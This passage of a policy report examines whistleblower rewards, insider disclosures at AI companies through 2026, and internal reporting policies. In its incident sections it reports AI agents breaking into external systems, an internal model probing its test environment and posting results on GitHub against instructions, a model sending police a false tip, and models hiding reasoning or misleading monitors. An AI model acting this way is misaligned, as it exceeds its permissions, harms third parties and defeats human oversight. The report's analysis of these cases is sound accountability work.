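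European fines can be much larger, because the AI Act sets their ceiling at 3% of turnover. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. A company with that much turnover in a full year would face a maximum fine of almost $1 billion.

| Hypothetical case | Money collected | 10% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum penalty under SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
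| An SEC settlement over a misleading score | $20 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Maximum EU fine on turnover of $33 billion | About $1 billion | About $100 million | About $300 million |

If the EU paid informants a share of fines, they would rarely receive the largest possible award, because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. But even a 2% chance of a $100 million award would be worth $2 million on average. A percentage reward can attract well-paid employees only if fines grow with the size of the company.

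### Do rewards make people report?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. To see whether money mattered, they compared health care with other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there can often seek rewards under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds but only 14% of the others.

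This is good evidence that large rewards matter, though health care differs from other industries in its regulation and record-keeping. The study could include only discovered frauds, and it describes people who could sue over a fraud for triple damages. A dangerous test result involves no stolen money, so the study doesn't show how many AI employees would report one for a smaller payment. Its other main finding applies more directly to them. In 82% of cases with a named employee, the employee reported losing the job, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

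Rewards may also prevent misconduct by making managers fear informants. Berger and Lee's *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) compares companies that Dodd-Frank newly exposed to this risk with companies that already faced a comparable one before 2010. State pension funds owned shares in the latter group, and state laws let informants sue over fraud against those funds. Fraud became 12 to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. Managers at an AI company would have a similar reason to avoid misleading investors, though a reward based on a $1 million penalty would give them less to fear.

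*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with regulators after American states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Of these studies, this one is the closest to the evaluator's situation, because the employees were reporting dangers and nobody offered them a share of a fine. However, unemployment benefits would replace very little of an AI engineer's income, so the equivalent for her would be a guarantee that she keeps her shares.

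Experiments can separate money from other motives. Feldman and Lobel, in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), asked about 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules, including a duty to report, protection from retaliation and rewards of different sizes. Rewards mattered most when people did not find the misconduct especially offensive. When people had strong moral reasons to report, a reward could be unnecessary or even make them less willing. However, the participants were only saying what they would do, and none of them risked a career.

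In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), participants could report a manager whose lawbreaking benefited the firm and harmed the public. Rewards made reporting more likely and did not substantially weaken the effect of social approval. Participants were also more willing to report under public scrutiny when the public understood the harm.

An evaluator who believes a model could help someone kill thousands of people already has a strong moral reason to report it, and a small payment might add nothing or feel insulting. The evidence better supports first removing the financial penalty for reporting, and offering large rewards for reports of less dramatic misconduct, such as quietly weakening a test.

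### Other ways to pay an AI informant

Congress usually creates awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, according to the National Whistleblower Center, and it has not yet set them for AI. Car safety has both standards and awards. Under a 2015 law, the federal road-safety regulator can pay industry employees 10 to 30% of penalties above $1 million when they report serious defects or related violations. In 2021, it paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer, for information about delayed recalls of cars with faulty engines. Kim reported a physical danger, and the regulator could pay him because carmakers have a legal duty to recall defective cars.

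The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, follows the same percentage model. It would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines collected from people who illegally export advanced AI chips. The model suits smuggling well because a shipment either had a licence or did not, and the fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. An unlicensed sale of $100 million in chips could therefore lead to a fine of $200 million and an award of $20 million to $60 million. The bill would not reward an evaluator who reported a dangerous score, because no export had taken place.

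Rewards can also be fixed instead of tied to the size of a fine. In autumn 2026, the Justice Department introduced payments of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges over health-care fraud or fraud in certain federal programmes, including those of the Department of War. It pays when prosecutors bring charges, without waiting for the case to end, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Fraud Division's Whistleblower Incentive Program* (2026). Faster payment would help an employee who had lost her job, but the maximum is less than three weeks' pay for an Anthropic engineer on the median total of $557,000 a year reported by Gitau and colleagues. The evaluator could also claim only if her report involved a federal programme and a crime.

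A fixed award for AI could be much larger and have a different trigger. For example, a law could require the government to pay $2 million when independent testers repeat the evaluator's first run and confirm that the model crosses the threshold. The government could pay without proving a violation or collecting a fine, but it would need skilled testers, access to the model and a rule about which tools and how many attempts to allow. Without that rule, the company and the evaluator would repeat their argument over which run was fair.

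The SEC pays informants from its Investor Protection Fund, which is financed by penalties from violators and held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. An AI fund could start with a levy on large developers, so that it could reward a warning that prevented harm even if no company had yet been fined. Developers would object that the levy made honest companies pay for others' misconduct. The fund could also run short of money if it promised very large awards.

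Compensation for lost equity would cost less than a general bounty, because only employees who lost equity would receive it. If the evaluator's company cancelled her shares worth $2 million, it would have to return them or pay her their value. A fund could advance part of the money while her case continued. Compensation would have addressed Kokotajlo's problem more directly than a share of a small fine. Valuing a private company's shares would be difficult, but a court could use the price in its latest tender offer. Compensation would not attract someone who cared only about profit, which may be an advantage for reports of danger.

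### False tips, delayed reports and the sale of secrets

Rewards can attract people with nothing useful to report. In an extreme example, two people submitted almost half of the SEC's 2025 tips. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reported that lawyers attribute a surge in tips to artificial intelligence. An AI safety office with a few dozen staff could not sort through 26,000 reports a year. Informants may also exaggerate a test score or leave out the test conditions.

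The SEC's rules reduce this risk but do not remove it. Informants must declare under penalty of perjury that their tips are true, and the SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims. It barred five claimants in fiscal 2025. An AI programme could limit awards to people with direct access to a developer's unpublished models or records, which would exclude most of the public. An employee could still be wrong, but would not be paid for the mistake if the programme confirmed results before paying.

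Delay is a more serious problem for AI. When the award is a share of the fine, an informant may earn more by waiting for the misconduct to grow. The evaluator's company has not yet released its model or misled many investors. If she reported immediately, the company might correct the score and pay no fine, so she would get nothing. The fine could be large if she waited until the launch.

The SEC tries to counter this by reducing awards to informants who wait too long, and it cut eight awards for this reason in fiscal 2025. According to Outten & Golden, the SEC noted in a July 2026 order that an informant who received about $3.5 million had waited at least 27 months. Informants also have a reason to hurry because a colleague might report first. But these rules developed for frauds that last for years, and a delay of three weeks would hardly affect an award. An AI programme would need to pay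 for prevention, perhaps with a fixed award that is highest before the release and falls afterwards.

Rewards could also encourage employees to copy secret files or seek bids for them. An employee who knows that a regulator will pay for a test result may realise that a rival company or a foreign government would pay more. She might also threaten to report her employer unless it paid her.

Stolen secrets already have a market, however, and a government reward gives an employee a lawful buyer who would use the information for enforcement. The SEC will not pay for information if a court finds that the informant broke criminal law to obtain it. She also doesn't need to take everything she can reach, because a tip that points to non-public evidence can be enough for investigators to demand the records from the company. An AI programme could go further and refuse awards to anyone who offered the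 information for sale or copied model weights. The evaluator could then describe the two runs and say where the company stores the results, without taking the test methods.

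## What AI insiders have disclosed, 2024 to December 2026

Since 2024, current and former employees of AI companies have criticised their employers in open letters, resignation posts, essays and anonymous interviews. Some revealed contract terms, such as the exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI. Most gave their opinion of a company's culture or of how fast the industry is moving. The evaluator would instead be disclosing a specific test result that her company had withheld. No public case up to December 2026 is clearly like hers, although a few come close.

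### Leaks and rushed tests at OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The firings followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reported that the company had advertised in January for an "insider risk investigator".

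Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He attributes his dismissal partly to a memo he sent the board about weak protection against espionage. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. He sent the memo while still an employee, but the public learned of it only after he left and described it in an interview.

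In July 2024, The New York Times reported, citing two anonymous insiders, that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public. The breach showed that OpenAI was vulnerable to theft, but not that one of its models could cause serious harm.

Other disclosures that summer concerned missing or hurried safety checks. Microsoft at first denied Kokotajlo's claim about GPT-4 in Bing, but later acknowledged that it had run a small test before getting a review from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The Washington Post then reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

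These claims are more concrete than a complaint about culture, and Microsoft's change of position shows that a former employee's second-hand account can be right even when the company denies it. They still differ from the evaluator's case. An employee who had too little time to test a model is warning that nobody knows how dangerous it is, which may be just as serious but gives outsiders no score to check.

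Staff changes in the team that ran OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks also became public indirectly. In July 2024, the company moved the head of its Preparedness team, Aleksander Mądry, to other work without announcing it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role weeks before he mentioned it on LinkedIn in April 2025. A spokesperson said OpenAI had moved all safety governance to its Safety Advisory Group and divided the Preparedness team's work among several other teams. Candela did not criticise the company, and nothing suggests that he left over a test result.

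### A dismissal and several resignations, January and February 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denies having discriminated against him. Both accounts come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sayidali and colleagues.

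The timing makes retaliation a reasonable suspicion, but the discrimination complaint may have been the real reason, and no public evidence settles the matter. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove that the dismissal was retaliation. That is too pessimistic if her objections counted as a protected disclosure, because rules of proof like those in Sarbanes-Oxley would favour her. Her bigger problem could be showing that a law protected her objections at all. She raised them inside the company while she worked there, and they concerned a product she thought was a bad idea, not a result that OpenAI was hiding.

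Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February and published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. He wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and noted that some departing researchers use such letters to promote themselves or a new company. Sharma, however, said he hoped to study poetry. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher also left that week over ethical concerns.

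Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so he presumably knew a good deal about Anthropic's work on that danger. His letter contains none of what he knew about it. Readers cannot tell from the letter whether he had no hidden danger to report or kept quiet because of his duty of confidentiality.

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who had left OpenAI earlier, made an accusation closer to suppression of findings. Before leaving, he accused the company, in an internal message to colleagues, of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's negative effects. If he was right, OpenAI was influencing which results the public saw. But his subject was economics, and his complaint was about discouraging publication in general and did not identify a finding about a dangerous model.

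### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in early September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported that Coxon believed neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

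Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up pay he would have earned by staying, not shares he already owned. In his interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he argued that because none of his Anthropic equity had vested, he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

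He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would later do so under pressure. He described models that recognise when someone is testing them, which makes test scores harder to trust, but he called this a daily fact of the work and did not present it as a secret. His resignation was a warning about where the industry was heading, and he expressly did not claim to have caught his employer hiding something.

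Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern rises with seniority. Neither appears to have suffered for it. At Anthropic, at least, senior staff could publicly express very alarming views about the industry without losing their jobs. Their cases are weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who published confidential test records.

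Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Soon afterwards the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, endorsed slowing the pace of frontier research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Coxon with the tipping point. The resignation probably helped, but more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. An authorised outside investigation helped prompt Coxon's warning, the best-known by an insider that year. He had reacted strongly to the resulting report, by the testing organisation METR, on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and he resigned days after it appeared.

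David Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks after Coxon's announcement and explained why in The Atlantic. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

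OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who had objected to the right-to-warn letter in 2024, called the central criticism "substantial and correct". Achiam had feared disclosures of confidential information, but Robinson's essay made a serious case without any obvious need for them.

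Among those who have spoken publicly, Robinson was one of the best placed to know whether a safety report had left something out. He had a more senior version of the job held by the technical writer whose manager tells him to delete the first score. He does not appear to have accused OpenAI of deleting a score. Mowshowitz identifies him as the lead writer of the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, and thinks the published report was full of alarming information. If so, OpenAI's problem with Astra was more its response to known dangers than a failure to disclose them.

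### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was working on a proposal that AI companies should not adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning from human monitors. Wang had signed the July letter on slowing AI development.

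The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, *The Information* had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source within weeks. Its security team suspected three researchers of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

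Each researcher recalls hearing a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR, or a third party, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and he had removed company secrets from it |
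| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak described as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself.

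The three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and let its researchers keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

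OpenAI stood by the dismissals, though. Its statement of 9 October, printed in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), cited "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak believes he was fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, and Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety.

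Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that three weak and different explanations for simultaneous dismissals look like pretexts. But a single leak investigation could also have uncovered three separate violations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz is sceptical of OpenAI because of its record, but accepts that a company with a good reason for the dismissals might have legal and ethical grounds for not publishing it. The public record shows only that OpenAI has given a general reason without evidence and that the researchers have denied it in detail.

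A court could require OpenAI to produce its evidence. The researchers would then need to show that they had made a protected disclosure. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who warn a manager about a catastrophic danger, but it does not list METR or an outside researcher as a recipient of such warnings. Their strongest claim would probably be based on the concerns they raised inside OpenAI, including Balesni's discussions with a senior executive.

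### Anonymous warnings about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported warnings from inside OpenAI and Anthropic about unreleased models, citing more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources described tests in which the systems were difficult or at times impossible to control. Some thought their companies should stop training new models.

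Several employees also thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were and feared they would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. The companies were considering whether to keep their strongest models for internal use, offer them to selected customers or stop training them, but had made no official decision.

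OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and said it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company disputed in its response that staff were worried. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year.

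The Axios report has too many sources to dismiss easily as one unhappy employee's grievance, but they are anonymous, so their claims are hard to check and readers cannot tell how many of them saw the tests themselves. Some of the behaviour was already public. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of the Axios report, cites incidents that OpenAI had described in July and Anthropic in October. In one, an internal OpenAI model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then posted its results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, although it had been instructed to send them through the company's private messaging system.

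Two days after the Axios report, Shaya Zarkesh published a signed criticism of Anthropic, which he updated on 1 December. He had joined the company in October 2024, led a team that built research infrastructure, and resigned about three months before writing. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He thinks the company has sped up the AI race by advancing AI capabilities itself and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that its distrust of competitors and China has hampered cooperation.

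His examples were public policies, such as Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause development on its own under certain conditions. He also gave the company a great deal of credit, including for bringing in outside evaluators and moving many researchers to safety work. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter.

Zarkesh's explanation of his own silence is more relevant to the evaluator than his view of the race. He argues that people who believe their company is the most responsible one find it easier to justify compromises that keep it ahead. He did not see how far this had affected his own reasoning until he left. An evaluator with the same belief might accept her managers' second run and never think to report the first score. A law against retaliation would not change her mind, because she would be silent from seeing no reason to speak, not from fear.

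### Whether anyone has revealed a withheld test result

A disclosure would clearly match the evaluator's case only if an insider revealed a specific dangerous finding and there was evidence that the company had withheld it. This section compares the known disclosures with that standard.

| Who spoke | Position at the time | Route | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and other OpenAI staff, 2024 | Mostly former employees | Press, and a complaint to the SEC | Contract terms |
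| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Employee when he wrote the memo | Board, then an interview after his dismissal | Judgment about security |
| People who described rushed tests, 2024 | Current and former employees | Press | Judgment about pace, with details of missed steps |
| Dismissed OpenAI executive, 2026 | Employee when she objected | Internal, then press reports | Judgment about a product |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Leaving Anthropic | Public letter | Judgment about culture |
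| Coxon, September 2026 | Leaving Anthropic | Post on X | Judgment about pace |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Just resigned from OpenAI | Magazine essay | Judgment about culture |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | Dismissed by OpenAI | Letter to a board committee, posts on X | Judgment about monitoring and culture |
| Axios's sources, November 2026 | Included current employees | Anonymous interviews | Judgments, with a general account of test behaviour |
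| Zarkesh, November to December 2026 | Former Anthropic employee | Personal website | Judgment about pace |

The Axios report comes closest, because its sources described dangerous behaviour that their companies had seen in tests of models nobody outside could examine. But the published accounts do not identify a particular test that either company had hidden, or the official or customer who should have received the result. Both companies had also reported comparable incidents themselves. It is fair to describe the report as disclosing test findings in general terms, but not as exposing a suppressed result.

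The Information's article on Astra may be another such disclosure. It appeared two days before OpenAI began releasing the model and described a property that could make dangerous behaviour harder to detect. But it concerned the model's design, not a test score, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Nobody has publicly established that the information came from an employee. OpenAI says its safety report for Astra covered how well people could monitor the model, so it is unclear how much the company would have left undisclosed without the article.

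The 2023 break-in at OpenAI best meets the other conditions. It was a specific event that the company had kept from the public, and people familiar with it told a newspaper. It fails the test only because the danger came from a hacker and not from a model. It shows that employees will sometimes reveal a concealed incident, though the public didn't hear of this one for more than a year.

### How incidents at real organisations came out

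In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly reached external systems without permission. These incidents are a useful comparison because non-employees could discover them.

Several of the incidents appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a November 2026 lawsuit by the fund and three other groups against five AI developers in California. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations, and it relies on press reports for the details below. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report and coverage from the time, and Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure of its three breaches.

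| Incident | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | The victim disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and METR reported on the scale of the attack in August |
| OpenAI model posts results publicly on GitHub | OpenAI described it in a report of 20 July | Ta Nea cited it in November |
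| Anthropic models breach three organisations during badly configured tests, from April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Press coverage the next day |
| OpenAI agent enters the Australian Medicare portal | Press reports on 23 September; who spoke first is unclear | The complaint cites it as unauthorised access to a government healthcare database |
| OpenAI agent tries to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library | Press report on 23 September; who spoke first is unclear | The New York Times listed it among four further targets |
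| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Officials, quoted in a press report of 12 October | Anthropic's October report described models submitting real online forms |
| Anthropic model gets around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data | Axios reported it on 25 October; its source is unclear | Reuters repeated the report |

The groups also sued Google, but all the examples in the complaint's introduction involve OpenAI or Anthropic models. It is unclear how any comparable incident at Google first became public.

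No incident in the table clearly became public because an employee reported it against the company's wishes. In every case where the original source is reasonably clear, it was a victim or a company. An insider may have been a source for one of the press reports, most plausibly the one about Georgia, since the others overlap with company or official accounts.

No OpenAI employee came forward first about the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI did not discover it until days after it happened, so for a time its staff had no finding to report. Hugging Face could see the intrusion in its own systems, but if the evaluator's managers hide her first score on a biology test, no outside organisation will find a record of it on its servers.

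METR's report was also less independent of the company than a victim's account. OpenAI chose to let the investigators in. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had six days of access at OpenAI's offices. The Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times describes METR's inquiry as limited. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. He and others made the investigation possible by doing their jobs, and nobody had to break a confidentiality agreement for the public to learn that hundreds of agents had taken part.

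The table is a small selection. By early October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving unauthorised access linked to its systems, though a notice did not always mean that an agent had seen confidential information. Most of those organisations have not publicly described what happened, so the routes in the table may not be typical. The complaint refers to reports that several developers were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events.

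### What the public record cannot show

An employee who follows the legal advice in most whistleblower guides will leave no public record of the disclosure. Reports to California's Attorney General, the SEC and the European AI Office are generally confidential, so any of these bodies could already have a test result that an AI company withheld.

The record is also skewed towards opinions rather than evidence. Coxon and Zarkesh could publish their views because a general judgment about a company rarely reveals a trade secret. Someone who knows a specific score that a company has hidden has much more reason to report it confidentially or keep quiet. Public disclosures of withheld results would therefore probably be rare even if companies withheld results fairly often.

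Successful complaints can also stay hidden from the public. If the evaluator objects to the second run and her company agrees to publish the first score, outsiders will see an accurate safety report but won't learn of her objection. Complaints are more likely to become public when the company refuses to act or the employee leaves.

The lack of a clear public case could mean that companies have hidden nothing, or that they have hidden dangerous results and every employee who knew has stayed silent. Resignations are not enough to determine which is true, because people resign for many reasons besides a concealed test.

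Litigation might eventually provide better evidence. If the court refuses to dismiss the lawsuit against the five developers, the plaintiffs could ask it to make the companies hand over internal test records, then compare those records with the published safety reports. The companies would probably ask the judge to keep the records confidential, arguing that they contain trade secrets or information that could help an attacker.

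## Reporting channels inside the companies and their effect on trust

An evaluator who objects to a changed test will probably complain inside her company first, and outsiders will rarely hear how the company handled the complaint. The companies' written policies give some idea of what would happen to it. They are also relevant to a common objection to whistleblowing, that people share less with a colleague who might report them.

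### The written policies

OpenAI issued its current Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026. It has separate procedures for AI safety concerns and misconduct, and which one applies could depend on the evaluator's wording.

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The company prefers staff to discuss these concerns in the normal course of work, but anyone can take one to the Compliance team, either directly or through the anonymous Integrity Line. Compliance consults relevant experts and asks whether the right people made the relevant decision with enough information. If they did, it can close the matter. It can also pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation and sets no deadline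 for it.

Misconduct includes breaking the law on AI safety or intentionally breaking OpenAI's own rules for developing and testing models. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, collects documents, interviews the people involved and normally updates the reporter within 30 days.

If the evaluator worked at OpenAI and reported only that the model's biology score worried her, Compliance might reply that her managers had seen both scores and trusted the lower one. If she reasonably believed they had deliberately weakened a test to get around the Preparedness Framework, she would do better to say so, because that would give Compliance an alleged violation to investigate. Even then, the 30-day update could arrive after the model's release.

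OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify someone who uses the Integrity Line anonymously, and investigators can send that person questions without learning their name. This would not help much if only a few people knew about the finding. OpenAI's policy also allows staff to contact government authorities without telling the company, and it names the California Attorney General's hotline. This permission does not cover contact with journalists or testing organisations such as METR, because they are not government authorities.

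Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists three internal channels: an alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer go to the company's president.

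The anonymous channel suits the evaluator because the Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for biological weapons, but it may not suit a colleague who tests whether models can hack. Anthropic's page lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53. If managers hid a hacking score, the colleague might have to rely on one of Anthropic's unpublished policies to report it.

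According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published only fragments of their whistleblowing policies or nothing at all. None appears to have released a full policy since. xAI's stated reason, in Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), was that its policy applies only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason not to publish it, because people considering a job there cannot read the policy before they join. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives publishing such a policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. Google and xAI both signed the code's safety chapter in 2025 but have not followed this example.

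| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only the part on its Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Fragments | No |
| AI dangers that staff may report | Any good-faith safety concern | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably breaches of its safety framework | No specific terms known | No specific terms known |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only partly, on the available evidence |
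| Who looks into a safety report | Compliance, with experts | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published policy clearly lets employees report directly to the board. At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board, and at Anthropic, the two people AIWI names as recipients of reports are both executives. Under SB 53, directors should receive some reports every quarter, but only after managers have handled them.

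Employees who take concerns directly to the board can prompt action, but they can also be disciplined for it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Leopold Aschenbrenner recalled that the board "hassled leadership about security" after reading his security memo, and that he received an official warning as a result.

### How outsiders grade the policies

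The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, scored eight developers on 29 criteria in November 2025 for its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had almost the same average, just under five out of ten. The table gives the overall averages and the scores on the criteria that matter most to the evaluator, all out of ten.

| Criterion | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
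|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Policy is easy to find | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Anonymous reports with two-way messages | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Separate route for complaints about executives | 10 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting deception and suppressed test results | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent investigators with technical expertise | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
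| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The criterion on suppressed test results matches the evaluator's complaint almost exactly. OpenAI scored zero on it, and its 2026 policy still does not mention suppressed results. The policy's examples of safety concerns do include breaches of the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes, which would probably cover her complaint. Google scored eight, but outsiders cannot check the wording because the institute relied partly on what companies told it privately.

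Some of the scores seem too high. All three leading companies got full marks for protecting staff who go to the media after other routes have failed. OpenAI's current policy mentions such protection only in an appendix on EU law, so an employee in San Francisco cannot count on it.

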